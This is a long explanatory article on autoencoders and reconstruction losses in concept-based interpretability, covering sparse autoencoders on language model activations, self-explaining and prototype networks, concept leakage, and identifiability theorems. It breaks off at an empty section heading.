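# Autoencoder reconstruction as a criterion for learned concepts: how the loss and the decoder shape what concepts encode

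## What does it mean to learn concepts by rebuilding the input?

An autoencoder is a pair of functions trained together. The encoder turns a piece of data into a list of numbers, called the code. The decoder produces a rebuilt version of the data from the code alone. Training adjusts both functions until the rebuilt version is close to the original. It needs no labels, because the correct output for each input is the input itself.

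Some researchers want an autoencoder to reconstruct its input accurately and also want its latents, the individual numbers in the code, to correspond to concepts. A concept here is a property of the data that a person could name, such as "diagonal stroke" in a handwritten digit or "text in French" in a web page. The usual alternative is to choose a concept, collect labelled examples and train a detector, but that finds only the concepts somebody thought to look for. An autoencoder might find others, though a latent may not always correspond to a single concept.

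The data an autoencoder rebuilds can be raw inputs, such as the pixels of an image. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), for example, attaches a decoder to an image classifier so that the classifier's concepts preserve information about the image. The data can also come from inside a neural network. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, and an autoencoder can learn to rebuild these vectors without receiving the text. The mathematics is the same as for pixels, but the concepts ideally describe what the network has computed about its input rather than the input itself.

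### The objective

Write x for the data, z for the code and x̂ for the rebuilt version. In much of this work the decoder is linear. It stores a set of vectors, the dictionary, and rebuilds the data by adding them up in the amounts that the code gives:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each vector dᵢ is an atom, and b is a fixed offset. The encoder is often just as plain: it multiplies the data by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common training objective as the average, over the data, of

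‖x − x̂‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, here the squared distance between the data and its reconstruction. Papers often report it as mean squared error (MSE). The second term is a penalty on the code, and λ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction error and the size of this penalty.

Without a penalty, an autoencoder with as many latents as the data have coordinates could copy the data straight into the code. Its reconstruction would be perfect, but its latents would just be the original coordinates. The usual remedy is to require sparsity, meaning that only a few latents are active (not zero) for any one input. The standard measure is L0, the average number of active latents per input. A count changes in jumps, which is awkward for training methods that make small adjustments, so many autoencoders instead penalise the sum of the latents' absolute values, known as the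 L1 penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with a hard limit, in which the encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

A raw squared error is hard to interpret without knowing how spread out the data are. Explained variance corrects for this by dividing the average squared error by the variance of the data (the average squared distance from the mean) and subtracting the result from one. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

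### An example by hand

Take data with two coordinates, no offset, and two atoms of length 1: (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder turns the input (2.6, 1.0) into the code (2, 1). The decoder computes

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

The first coordinate is right and the second is 0.2 too low, so the squared error is 0² + 0.2² = 0.04.

A second input, (0.6, 1.0), has the code (0, 1). The decoder returns (0.6, 0.8), which is again 0.2 too low in the second coordinate, so the average squared error stays at 0.04. The first input has two active latents and the second has one, so L0 is 1.5. The mean of the two inputs is (1.6, 1.0). Each input is 1 away from it, so the variance is 1, and the explained variance is 1 − 0.04/1 = 0.96.

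The code (1.85, 1.25) reconstructs the first input better than (2, 1) does, rebuilding (2.6, 1.0) exactly. But its L1 penalty is 3.1, compared with 3 for (2, 1), so which code has the lower loss depends on λ. At λ = 0.4, both have a total loss of 1.24. A third code, (1.725, 1.125), has a lower loss of 1.19, although it rebuilds the input as (2.4, 0.9), getting both coordinates wrong. The L1 penalty pulls active latents towards zero even when the right ones are active, and Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason for abandoning the penalty.

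The L1 penalty can also be lowered without changing the reconstruction. If both atoms become ten times longer and every latent ten times smaller, the decoder's output stays the same, but the penalty falls to a tenth of its value. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by fixing the length of every atom at 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each latent by the length of its atom inside the penalty.

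### Why a decoder ties the code to the data

Suppose the encoder ignores its input and returns the code (1, 1) every time. The decoder then outputs (1.6, 0.8) every time, and the average squared error on the two inputs above is 1.04. An offset could improve this slightly by moving the output to the mean, (1.6, 1.0), where the error is exactly 1. No constant output can do better. For any fixed vector c,

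average of ‖x − c‖² = variance + ‖c − mean‖²

so a constant code leaves at least the full variance of the data as error, and its explained variance is at best 0.

The sparsity penalty alone would favour a code of all zeros, since that makes the penalty zero. The reconstruction term rules this out. Zhao (2026) similarly writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that without this term, the encoder could produce arbitrary sparse labels from which nobody could recover the activation.

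The same reasoning covers an encoder that ignores only part of its input. If two inputs a distance D apart share a code, the decoder gives both the same output, so their average squared error is at least D²/4. A low error therefore requires inputs that differ a lot to have different codes.

Reconstruction constrains the code as a whole. The latents together must carry the information needed to rebuild the input, but they can divide it up in different ways, so quite different dictionaries may satisfy the constraint equally well.

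### From image patches to language models

The objective is older than its use on neural networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why certain cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular position, angle and scale. They conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, so that any one image can be described with a few descriptors from a large set. To test this, they took 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest and learned 192 atoms by minimising squared reconstruction error plus a sparseness penalty. After about 400,000 patch presentations, the great majority of the atoms were small, oriented, edge-like patterns. The reconstructions explained 90% of the image variance.

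They compare their method with principal components analysis, which also rebuilds images from a weighted sum of patterns but requires the patterns to be at right angles to one another and picks them to capture as much variance as possible. The patterns it finds in natural scenes spread across the whole patch, and most look nothing like what the cells respond to. Both methods aim to rebuild the image, so the difference in what they learn comes from the other conditions on the code and the atoms.

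Olshausen and Field searched for the best coefficients for each patch by repeated small improvements, rather than computing them with an encoder in the modern sense. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused particularly on dictionaries with more atoms than the data have dimensions. Such dictionaries became important about 25 years later, when researchers tried to interpret the activations of language models.

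Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. If so, finding the properties means finding a dictionary of directions, called atoms, that has more atoms than the space has dimensions and uses only a few at once. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the sparse coding problem that Olshausen and Field had studied.

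Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tested the simplest version, a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty, on toy data built from known directions so that the results could be checked. The autoencoder did better than some had expected. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied such sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Pythia, a family of small open language models. The next month, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained an SAE on 8 billion activations to split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents.

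Bricken and colleagues tried classic methods that search for each code separately, but preferred a simple encoder for two reasons. First, it scales to very large datasets. Second, a powerful search might recover properties that the language model itself cannot extract from its activations, whereas the encoder resembles the model's own layers and should have about the same power. The second reason is a plausibility argument, but it shows that the encoder's weakness was partly deliberate.

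Researchers quickly scaled up SAEs. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In June Gao and colleagues at OpenAI followed with an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. By 2026 SAEs were also being published as tools. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides them for every layer of seven Qwen models, with between 32,000 and 128,000 latents and an L0 of 50 or 100.

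Explained variance should be compared with care across these projects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes measurements of public SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B. At layer 6, an SAE with about 16,000 latents, 38 of them active at a time, leaves 23% of the variance unexplained. One with about 64,000 latents, 118 of them active, leaves 12%. Because the second SAE has a larger dictionary and uses about three times as many latents on each token, its better score does not show that its latents are better concepts. Gao and colleagues also note that comparing SAEs with different dictionary sizes is unfair because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach.

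### What the objective does not mention

The formula rewards a code for being sparse and for rebuilding the data. It has no term for whether people can understand the code, so readers have to check that afterwards. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent, which could assign an atom to every possible activation. It would rebuild everything perfectly at the lowest possible L0, but it would have no structure. In the two-input example, a dictionary whose atoms point exactly at (2.6, 1.0) and (0.6, 1.0) only memorises the data, yet it has zero error and an L0 of 1.

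Real SAEs are far from that limit, and there is good evidence that their latents are often interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each latent from examples of text that activate it, then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. A latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, the latents scored well above single neurons and principal components in the early layers, but the advantage had almost vanished by the last layer. Scores also varied widely among latents trained with the same objective. The first five in one dictionary ranged from 0.57 (the number 5 and, more weakly, some names and nouns) to −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object"). Bricken and colleagues looked for a single, easily computed measure of whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory, and relied on inspection alongside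 the reconstruction loss.

The formula also includes nothing about the network that produced the activations. An activation can carry information that no later layer uses, and an SAE has to rebuild that information too to reach a low error. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their latents could in theory represent structure in the training text alone, with no relevance to what the network does, so they tested for this. One latent appeared to stand for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When they removed the latent's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE's training had never used the model's predictions, so this result is independent evidence that the network relies on that latent's direction. However, each latent needs its own test, and a convincing description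 can't replace one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network doesn't necessarily use a feature that words describe well.

Reconstructing raw inputs leaves an even wider gap, because the objective then involves no network. Olshausen and Field's atoms describe photographs, so the researchers had to compare them with measurements of real cells to connect them with the brain. The match was good but approximate, with an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves for the atoms and about 1.5 for the cells.

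## What does a reconstruction term do for concepts trained inside a classifier?

If a classifier computes its prediction from learned concepts, those concepts are part of how it reaches an answer, so nobody has to establish the link afterwards. Reconstructing photographs does not connect concepts to a network's behaviour in this way. Between 2017 and 2022, several groups built image classifiers of this kind and added a decoder so that the concepts would describe the image as well as predict its label.

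### The self-explaining neural network

Linear models are easy to explain because each input has a fixed weight and the contributions simply add up. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted to keep this property in a deep network. Their self-explaining neural network (SENN) computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here h is the encoder, and hᵢ(x) is the amount of concept i in the input. The relevance θᵢ(x) is how strongly that concept counts for or against a class. Each class's score is its own sum of concept values multiplied by their relevances, so a concept with a value of 0.8 and a relevance of 2 for the class "7" adds 1.6 to that class's score. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their values and relevances.

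Unlike the weights in a linear model, the relevances come from a neural network and change with the input. This flexibility could make the concepts pointless. Suppose there is only one concept, it always equals 1, and θ₁(x) is the output of an ordinary classifier. The formula then reproduces that classifier exactly and explains nothing. SENN's training discourages this with a stability loss:

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

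The matrix Jₕ(x) contains the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. If the relevances were constants, the two terms would be equal by the chain rule, so the loss measures how far the network is, near x, from a linear model of its concepts. In the one-concept example, h is constant, so Jₕ is zero and only the gradient of the prediction remains in the loss.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make three demands of the concepts. Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information about the input. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent an input. Grounding means that people can understand each concept immediately. The full loss is

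classification loss + λ × stability loss + ξ × reconstruction loss

The first term makes the weighted sum predict the label, the second keeps the relevances steady between similar inputs, and the third enforces fidelity by training h as an autoencoder. Diversity is supposed to come from sparsity, which has no separate term in this formula. The appendix sets ξ to 0.00002 and calls it the "sparsity strength parameter". Grounding happens after training and is not part of the loss. The researchers display each concept as a small grid of the training images in which it is most active.

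They tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images, with only a handful of concepts so that different digits would have to share them. The grid for Concept 3 seemed to show diagonal strokes, mostly from 7s, and the concept counted strongly towards the prediction for both example digits. Concept 4 consisted largely of stylized 2s and counted against the predicted class for one of the two. The network's accuracy was 99.03%, only slightly below the 99.11% it reached without the stability loss.

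The researchers named the concepts by interpreting the grids, and a grid full of 7s would fit "seven" about as well as "diagonal stroke". On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the concepts mostly followed dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. These concepts could still help explain errors. When the network mistook one deer for a ship, the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". But the experiments vary only the stability loss and never remove the reconstruction term, so they can't show whether the decoder contributed to the diagonal strokes.

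### Prototypes that the decoder can draw

SENN uses its decoder only in training. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) had already used a decoder both in training and to show people what the network had learned. Their encoder compresses a 784-pixel image of a digit into a code of 40 numbers. The network also learns 15 prototypes, points in the same 40-dimensional space, and classifies a digit by the squared distances from its code to the prototypes. Because a prototype has the same form as a code, the decoder can turn it into a picture.

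The loss has four terms. Two are the classification error and the reconstruction error. The third, R₁, is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, and the fourth, R₂, is the average squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype.

Li and colleagues tested R₁ and R₂ on computer-generated pictures of cars, where the task was to identify the viewing angle. Without R₁, which keeps prototypes close to the codes of real images, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images, even though the reconstruction term was still in place. The reconstruction term constrains the decoder's output only for the codes of real images, so a prototype far from all of them can decode to anything. Without R₂, some prototypes were nearly identical, and the prototypes together missed parts of the data.

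Adding prototypes and a decoder hardly affected accuracy. On MNIST, the full network scored 99.22%, a version without prototypes 99.24%, and an ordinary network with neither 99.23%. On the car images, the network scored 93.5% with the decoder and prototypes and 94.2% without them, a difference of one image in a test set of 154.

The pictures are harder to interpret. All the car prototypes had the same average colour, and prototypes for a set of clothing images lost details such as stripes and collars. Li and colleagues think this suggests that the network had learned which information matters for the label. That may be right, since colour doesn't help to identify a car's angle. However, R₂ also pulls each prototype towards the middle of a cluster of codes. If the cars in a cluster differ in colour, the middle could decode to an average colour even if every individual code contained its car's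 colour.

A prototype's picture can also mislead readers about how the network uses it, so they need to see the weights too. One of the digit prototypes looks like a 2, but its weights connect it more strongly to 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) than to 2 (−2.69). A negative weight here means that a class's score falls as distance from the prototype grows.

### Training without the decoder

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, did remove the reconstruction term. They start with a standard image classifier and add a small layer that turns its internal features into concepts, each a single number. A decoder rebuilds the image from the concepts, and a second, very simple classifier predicts the label from them. The loss is

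classification loss + α × reconstruction loss + β × fidelity loss

The fidelity loss here measures how much the main classifier disagrees with the simple one that receives only the concepts. SENN uses "fidelity" in a different sense.

The network outperformed SENN on four datasets without using any concept labels. Its accuracy was 91.68% against 84.50% on CIFAR-10, and 65.09% against 58.55% on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes. But these predictions come from the main classifier, which bypasses the concepts. A second classifier that uses only the concepts scored 90.86% on CIFAR-10 and 59.73% on ImageNet, so most of the advantage on ImageNet disappears. The two classifiers also agreed on only 90.22% of ImageNet images, so for about one image in ten, the concepts explain a different answer from the one the network gives.

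Sarkar and colleagues tested what the decoder contributed by training the network on CIFAR-10 without it, leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy was slightly higher, but the images that most activated a concept were a mixture that was hard to describe, whereas they had something visible in common when the decoder was included.

This is direct but limited evidence that a reconstruction term can change which concepts a classifier learns. The comparison covers one dataset and shows five concepts from each network, and the researchers judged these concepts by eye. The coherent concepts also mostly matched single classes, such as cats or frogs. With ten concepts and ten classes, the network may have learned little more than the labels.

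### Two demands on the same latents

It makes sense that accuracy rose a little without the decoder. A classifier needs only the properties that distinguish the classes, while a decoder also needs stroke thickness, object position, background and anything else that affects many pixels.

*Escaping Local Views* (2026), which applies a reconstruction loss to concepts for teams of learning agents, derives a link between that loss and mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If the decoder's output is treated as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, minimising the mean squared error maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the input and the concepts. Like the reconstruction loss, this bound applies to the code as a whole, so it does not depend on which latent carries the information.

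When there are only a few latents, the extra information has to go into latents the classifier already uses. For example, a latent for "seven" might take the value 1.0 for thick sevens and 0.9 for thin ones. This difference barely affects the predicted label, but a flexible decoder can use it to draw the stroke at the right thickness. A grid of the images that most activate the latent would still show only sevens.

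Researchers call this kind of extra content leakage. They have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, which learn concepts from labelled examples. These models have no decoder, so the pressure comes from the classification task. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that improves its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team within the concept "young". Leakage doesn't directly harm a model's performance, so it is hard to notice.

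There are several ways to measure leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines it as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the learned concepts ĉ add about the label y once the true concepts c are known. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguish this from leakage between concepts, where the latent for one concept carries too much information about another.

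These measures have limited use for SENN and related models. They require the true concepts, and a network that learns concepts without concept labels has none to compare with. I(y; ĉ | c) also counts only information about the class label, so it would miss the thickness hidden in the latent for "seven" unless thickness helped predict the class, even though encoding thickness helps the decoder reconstruct the input.

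### Separating the concepts from the rest of the code

One remedy is to encode the extra information in separate latents. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) does this with a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a probability distribution over codes and whose loss penalises distributions that stray from a chosen prior. A GlanceNet splits the code into concept latents, which go to both the classifier and the decoder, and "opaque" latents, which go only to the decoder. An opaque latent can encode stroke thickness without affecting the prediction. Besides the reconstruction, classification and penalty terms, the loss includes a term that ties the concept latents to concept labels for some of the examples.

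Marconato and colleagues also give their own definition of leakage. They assume that underlying factors, such as shape, size and position, generated each image. They call a latent aligned with a factor if that factor alone determines the latent's value and the value always moves in the same direction as the factor increases. Leakage can occur when some factors vary in the training data, others stay fixed, and the two groups are statistically dependent. The latents leak if they carry information about the fixed factors when the model is given data in which those factors vary.

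The main test in GlanceNets repeats an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. A model learns two latents, for "4" and "5", from images of those two digits only. The latents are then used to classify the other eight digits as odd or even, which should be impossible. The leakage score is 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so guessing scores 0. A concept bottleneck model scored about 28%, equivalent to 64% accuracy, and a GlanceNet scored about 2%.

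However, the improvement comes mostly from a different safeguard. A GlanceNet rejects an input if its code is too far from those of the training classes or if its reconstruction error is too high. In one illustration, it rejects a 3 for the first reason and an 8 for the second, so the decoder also helps detect unfamiliar images. In the digit test, it rejected about 85% of the images, and Marconato and colleagues gave each of these a random label. Without the rejection step, leakage rose back to around 30%. If the accepted 15% had leaked at that rate, the overall score would have been 0.15 × 30%, or 4.5%, so rejection accounts for most of the drop.

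In a second test on dSprites, a set of simple synthetic shapes, the GlanceNet without rejection leaked 98%, compared with 80% for the bottleneck model. Rejection again made the leakage negligible. The latents evidently still contained the information, and Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment isn't enough to prevent leakage. The digit test used only the two concept latents, so it doesn't show how much opaque latents would help.

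The evidence on alignment is stronger. Across three datasets and five amounts of concept labelling, GlanceNets were better aligned than bottleneck models in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as accurate in 14. But they need concept labels, which *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) counts as a major downside. Marconato and colleagues argue that the need for labels is unavoidable because an unsupervised network such as SENN cannot guarantee alignment.

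### A pretrained generator as the decoder

More recent work focuses on the decoder. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* that earlier unsupervised networks trained a decoder but didn't use it to visualize the concepts. Most relied on the images that activate a concept most strongly, but in large photographs it is hard to tell which part of the image activates it. If five pictures of the same bird activate a concept, the concept could stand for the bird's head, its wings or the branch it is sitting on.

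The VisCoIN network connects a pretrained image classifier to StyleGAN2-ADA, a pretrained generator that produces realistic images from vectors of numbers. Both models stay unchanged, and only the three small parts between them are trained. The first part computes 64 or 256 concepts from the classifier's hidden layers, the second predicts the class from these concepts with a linear layer, and the third, the concept translator, turns them into input for the generator. To inspect a concept, a user multiplies its value by up to four and watches how the generated image changes. For one concept, a bird's red eye becomes larger.

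The reconstruction loss compares the original and generated images pixel by pixel and with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. It also has a term, weighted by γ, that penalises the generated image if the original classifier labels it differently from the original image. Other terms make the linear layer match the classifier's predictions, keep the concepts sparse and discourage duplicates.

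On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird, VisCoIN reached 79.44% accuracy, compared with 80.56% for the unmodified classifier and 77.2% for FLINT, an earlier network by Parekh and colleagues. Sarkar and colleagues' network reached 51.76%, but Parekh and colleagues mostly ran it with its default settings, so that comparison may be unfair. FLINT had a lower pixel error than VisCoIN (0.113 against 0.161), but VisCoIN's images looked closer to the originals, with an LPIPS distance of 0.545 against FLINT's 0.712.

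To check that the concepts matter for the prediction, Parekh and colleagues set the most relevant ones to zero, regenerated the image and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. When they removed every concept with a relevance above 0.1, the median fall on CUB-200 was 0.251 for VisCoIN and 0.004 for FLINT. Removing the same number of concepts at random gave 0.034.

The results for different values of γ show how the two demands compete. Here the faithfulness score is the median fall in probability after removing concepts with a relevance above 0.2:

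| γ | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Pixel error (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.520 |
| 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.161 | 0.545 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.192 | 0.607 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.209 | 0.634 |

At γ = 0 the reconstructions are closest to the originals, yet removing the most relevant concepts has almost no effect on the predicted class. The details that separate two species of bird may occupy few pixels, so an image can be a good copy by the usual measures and still lack them. Raising γ restores these details but makes the rest of the image less accurate. Some of the gain in faithfulness is built in, however, because a higher γ favors generated images that keep their class, and the faithfulness score is a change in class probability on generated images.

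Parekh and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 for the birds to prioritize image quality. At this setting, VisCoIN classifies only 58% of its own reconstructions correctly, about 21 percentage points below its accuracy on the original photographs. (The corresponding figure for FLINT is 4.5%.) The images a user inspects have therefore lost much of the information the classification depends on.

VisCoIN also has an additional "support" code, similar to GlanceNets' opaque latents, that goes to the generator but not to the linear layer that predicts the class. Adding this code lowered the LPIPS distance from 0.584 to 0.545, a bigger improvement than doubling the number of concepts to 512 without it.

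Even so, some concepts mixed more than one feature. Increasing one made a face squint and grow a beard. In a version with a different generator, a single concept controlved both smiling and long hair. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the learned concepts match human ones, but argue that their method makes mismatches easier to spot. Spotting them depends on the generator, which may be unable to draw some features and may add detail that the concepts didn't specify.

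### More room for each concept

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) relieves the pressure in another way, by letting each concept carry more information. In its network, LCBM, each concept has an on/off value and an embedding, a vector that describes the form the concept takes in a particular image. For "vehicle", the embedding might record colour and size. The decoder rebuilds the image from the embeddings of the active concepts. The loss has a reconstruction term, a classification term and a penalty that keeps each concept's average rate of activity near a chosen level.

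On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, LCBM was limited to 30 concepts. Its reconstruction error was 0.72, compared with 1.10 for SENN. Its accuracy was up to 17% better than the runner-up's and up to 50% better than the weakest competitor's. The weakest competitor was a version of the BotCL network that also relies on reconstruction; another version replaces the decoder with a contrastive loss. De Santis and colleagues also asked 72 people to match images to concepts, find the odd one out and name the concepts. The researchers report that LCBM's concepts were easier to interpret.

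LCBM's reconstruction error is lower partly because it gives each concept a whole vector, while SENN has to fit each concept into one number. LCBM also computes each concept's weight in the prediction from that vector, so someone who knows that "vehicle" is active and counts towards "truck" still doesn't know whether the colour or the size made the difference. Parisini and colleagues found several kinds of leakage, one of them there by design, in Concept Embedding Models, an older supervised method that also gives each concept a vector. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage isn't always bad.

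Other methods avoid the competition by learning concepts from a classifier that has already been trained. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) describes a family of these methods that, like sparse autoencoders, reconstruct the classifier's internal representations. The classifier doesn't change, so the concepts can't reduce its accuracy. But they only explain what its later layers would do with the reconstructed representation, and the original classifier may behave differently wherever the reconstruction is imperfect.

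## Does accurate reconstruction single out one set of concepts?

Accurate reconstruction alone does not single out one set of concepts. Different codes can reconstruct the data equally well, and someone who inspected their latents one at a time would name a different set of concepts for each code. Concepts are identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one set, up to harmless changes such as reordering.

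### Rotating the code

Take a linear decoder with no offset and write it as a matrix D whose columns are the atoms, so that x̂ = Dz. Let R be a rotation. Its transpose Rᵀ turns everything back again, so

(DR)(Rᵀz) = D(RRᵀ)z = Dz

The dictionary DR with the code Rᵀz gives the same output as D with z, for every input.

Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the data are the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2). The codes are then also (2, 0) and (0, 2). Rotating by 45 degrees gives the atoms (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the codes become (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 1.41). The decoder still returns the first input:

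1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) − 1.41 × (−0.71, 0.71) = (2, 0)

If the first original atom stood for stroke thickness and the second for slant, each latent of the rotated code would mix the two, even though both codes have zero reconstruction error.

Requiring sparse codes breaks this tie in favor of the original dictionary. Each input activates one latent in the original code and two in the rotated one, and the L1 penalty rises from 2 to 2.83. The usual SAE encoder also can't produce the code (1.41, −1.41), because it replaces negative numbers with zero. An SAE would need (0.71, −0.71) as a third atom to imitate the rotated dictionary.

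Sparsity helps here because the two properties occur separately. If the inputs were (2, 2) and (−2, 2) instead, the rotated dictionary would need one active latent per input and the original would need two. A sparsity penalty favours whichever dictionary uses fewer active latents on the data, which may not be the one a person would choose.

### An impossibility theorem

Before SAEs, much of the research on this problem used variational autoencoders with nonlinear decoders. This research aimed for disentanglement, in which each latent responds to only one of the factors that generated an image, such as an object's position, size or colour. Many methods tried to achieve this by pushing the latents to be statistically independent. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that independence does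 not guarantee disentanglement.

Their theorem assumes two or more independent factors, so that p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). It then guarantees infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, every coordinate of f(z) changes when any coordinate of z changes (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j).

If a decoder g generates the images from z, a decoder that inverts f and then applies g generates the same images from f(z). The new latents are as independent as the old ones, but each depends on all the true factors. No method can identify the right set of latents from the images alone.

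When the factors follow bell curves of equal width, a rotation is enough to show this, because a round cloud of points looks the same after it is rotated. A square cloud doesn't, but the theorem covers that case with more complicated functions. Locatello and colleagues stress that disentanglement may still be possible in practice. It requires assumptions that narrow down the models, and the data must satisfy those assumptions.

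They then tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six penalty strengths and seven sets of images with known factors, with 50 random seeds for each combination. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On average, the method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A model with a lucky seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with an unlucky seed and a good penalty strength.

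Without labels, Locatello and colleagues could not reliably identify the runs that happened to score well on disentanglement. Reconstruction error and the other label-free measures they checked had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. Tuning the penalty on one labelled dataset and reusing it on another helped little, as the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 59.3% of the time.

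All the models had the same architecture, so the experiment compares penalties and doesn't test whether a different kind of decoder would help.

### Restricting the decoder

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, obtained a positive result by restricting the decoder's form. They divide the latents into blocks, and the decoder adds up one function per block:

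x̂ = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_L(z_L)

For an image of two balls, z₁ could encode the position of the first ball and z₂ that of the second. The decoder applies a separate function to each variable to produce an image, then adds the two images together.

A small example shows why this can rule out a rotation. Suppose each block is a single number and the true image is z₁²a + z₂²b, where a and b are fixed patterns of pixels. Rotate the latents by 45 degrees, so that z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2. The same image is now

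½(u₁² + u₂²)(a + b) + u₁u₂(a − b)

The last term multiplies the two new latents, and no sum of a function of u₁ and a function of u₂ can produce it. An additive decoder therefore can't rebuild the images from the rotated latents, and the mixture shows up as reconstruction error. The argument fails if a and b are the same pattern, because the product term vanishes, or if the functions are linear, because no products arise. So it doesn't cover linear decoders, even though they are always additive. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, can mix a linear decoder's latents.

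Their theorem needs several conditions:

- A smooth, invertible, additive function generated the data, and the learned decoder has the same form and the same number of latents.
- The true function is "sufficiently nonlinear". At every point, the first and second derivatives of its block functions are linearly independent, which excludes both exceptions above.
- The factor values in the training data form a connected region, and no block function gives the same output for two different inputs.
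- The reconstruction is perfect.

Each learned block then corresponds to exactly one true block, up to reordering and an invertible transformation within each block. The factors don't have to be independent, so the theorem still applies if one ball tends to follow the other. But the theorem only separates the blocks, so the two latents for a ball might describe its position along tilted axes instead of horizontal and vertical ones.

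Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on 64 × 64 pixel images of two balls, training each kind of decoder with ten random initializations. They scored how well each learned block predicted one ball's position, out of 100. When the balls moved only up and down, the additive decoder scored 91.5 and an unrestricted one 70.6. When they moved freely and independently, the scores were 92.2 and 53.9. Both decoders had very small reconstruction errors, so the error could not be used to detect that the unrestricted one had mixed up the balls. The additive decoder could also generate images with both balls in the upper half, a combination missing from its training data.

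The conditions exclude many ordinary images. A sum can't represent one object hiding another, so the researchers removed such images from the dataset of freely moving balls. Two identical objects also violate the invertibility condition, because swapping them leaves the image unchanged.

### Letting concepts interact a little

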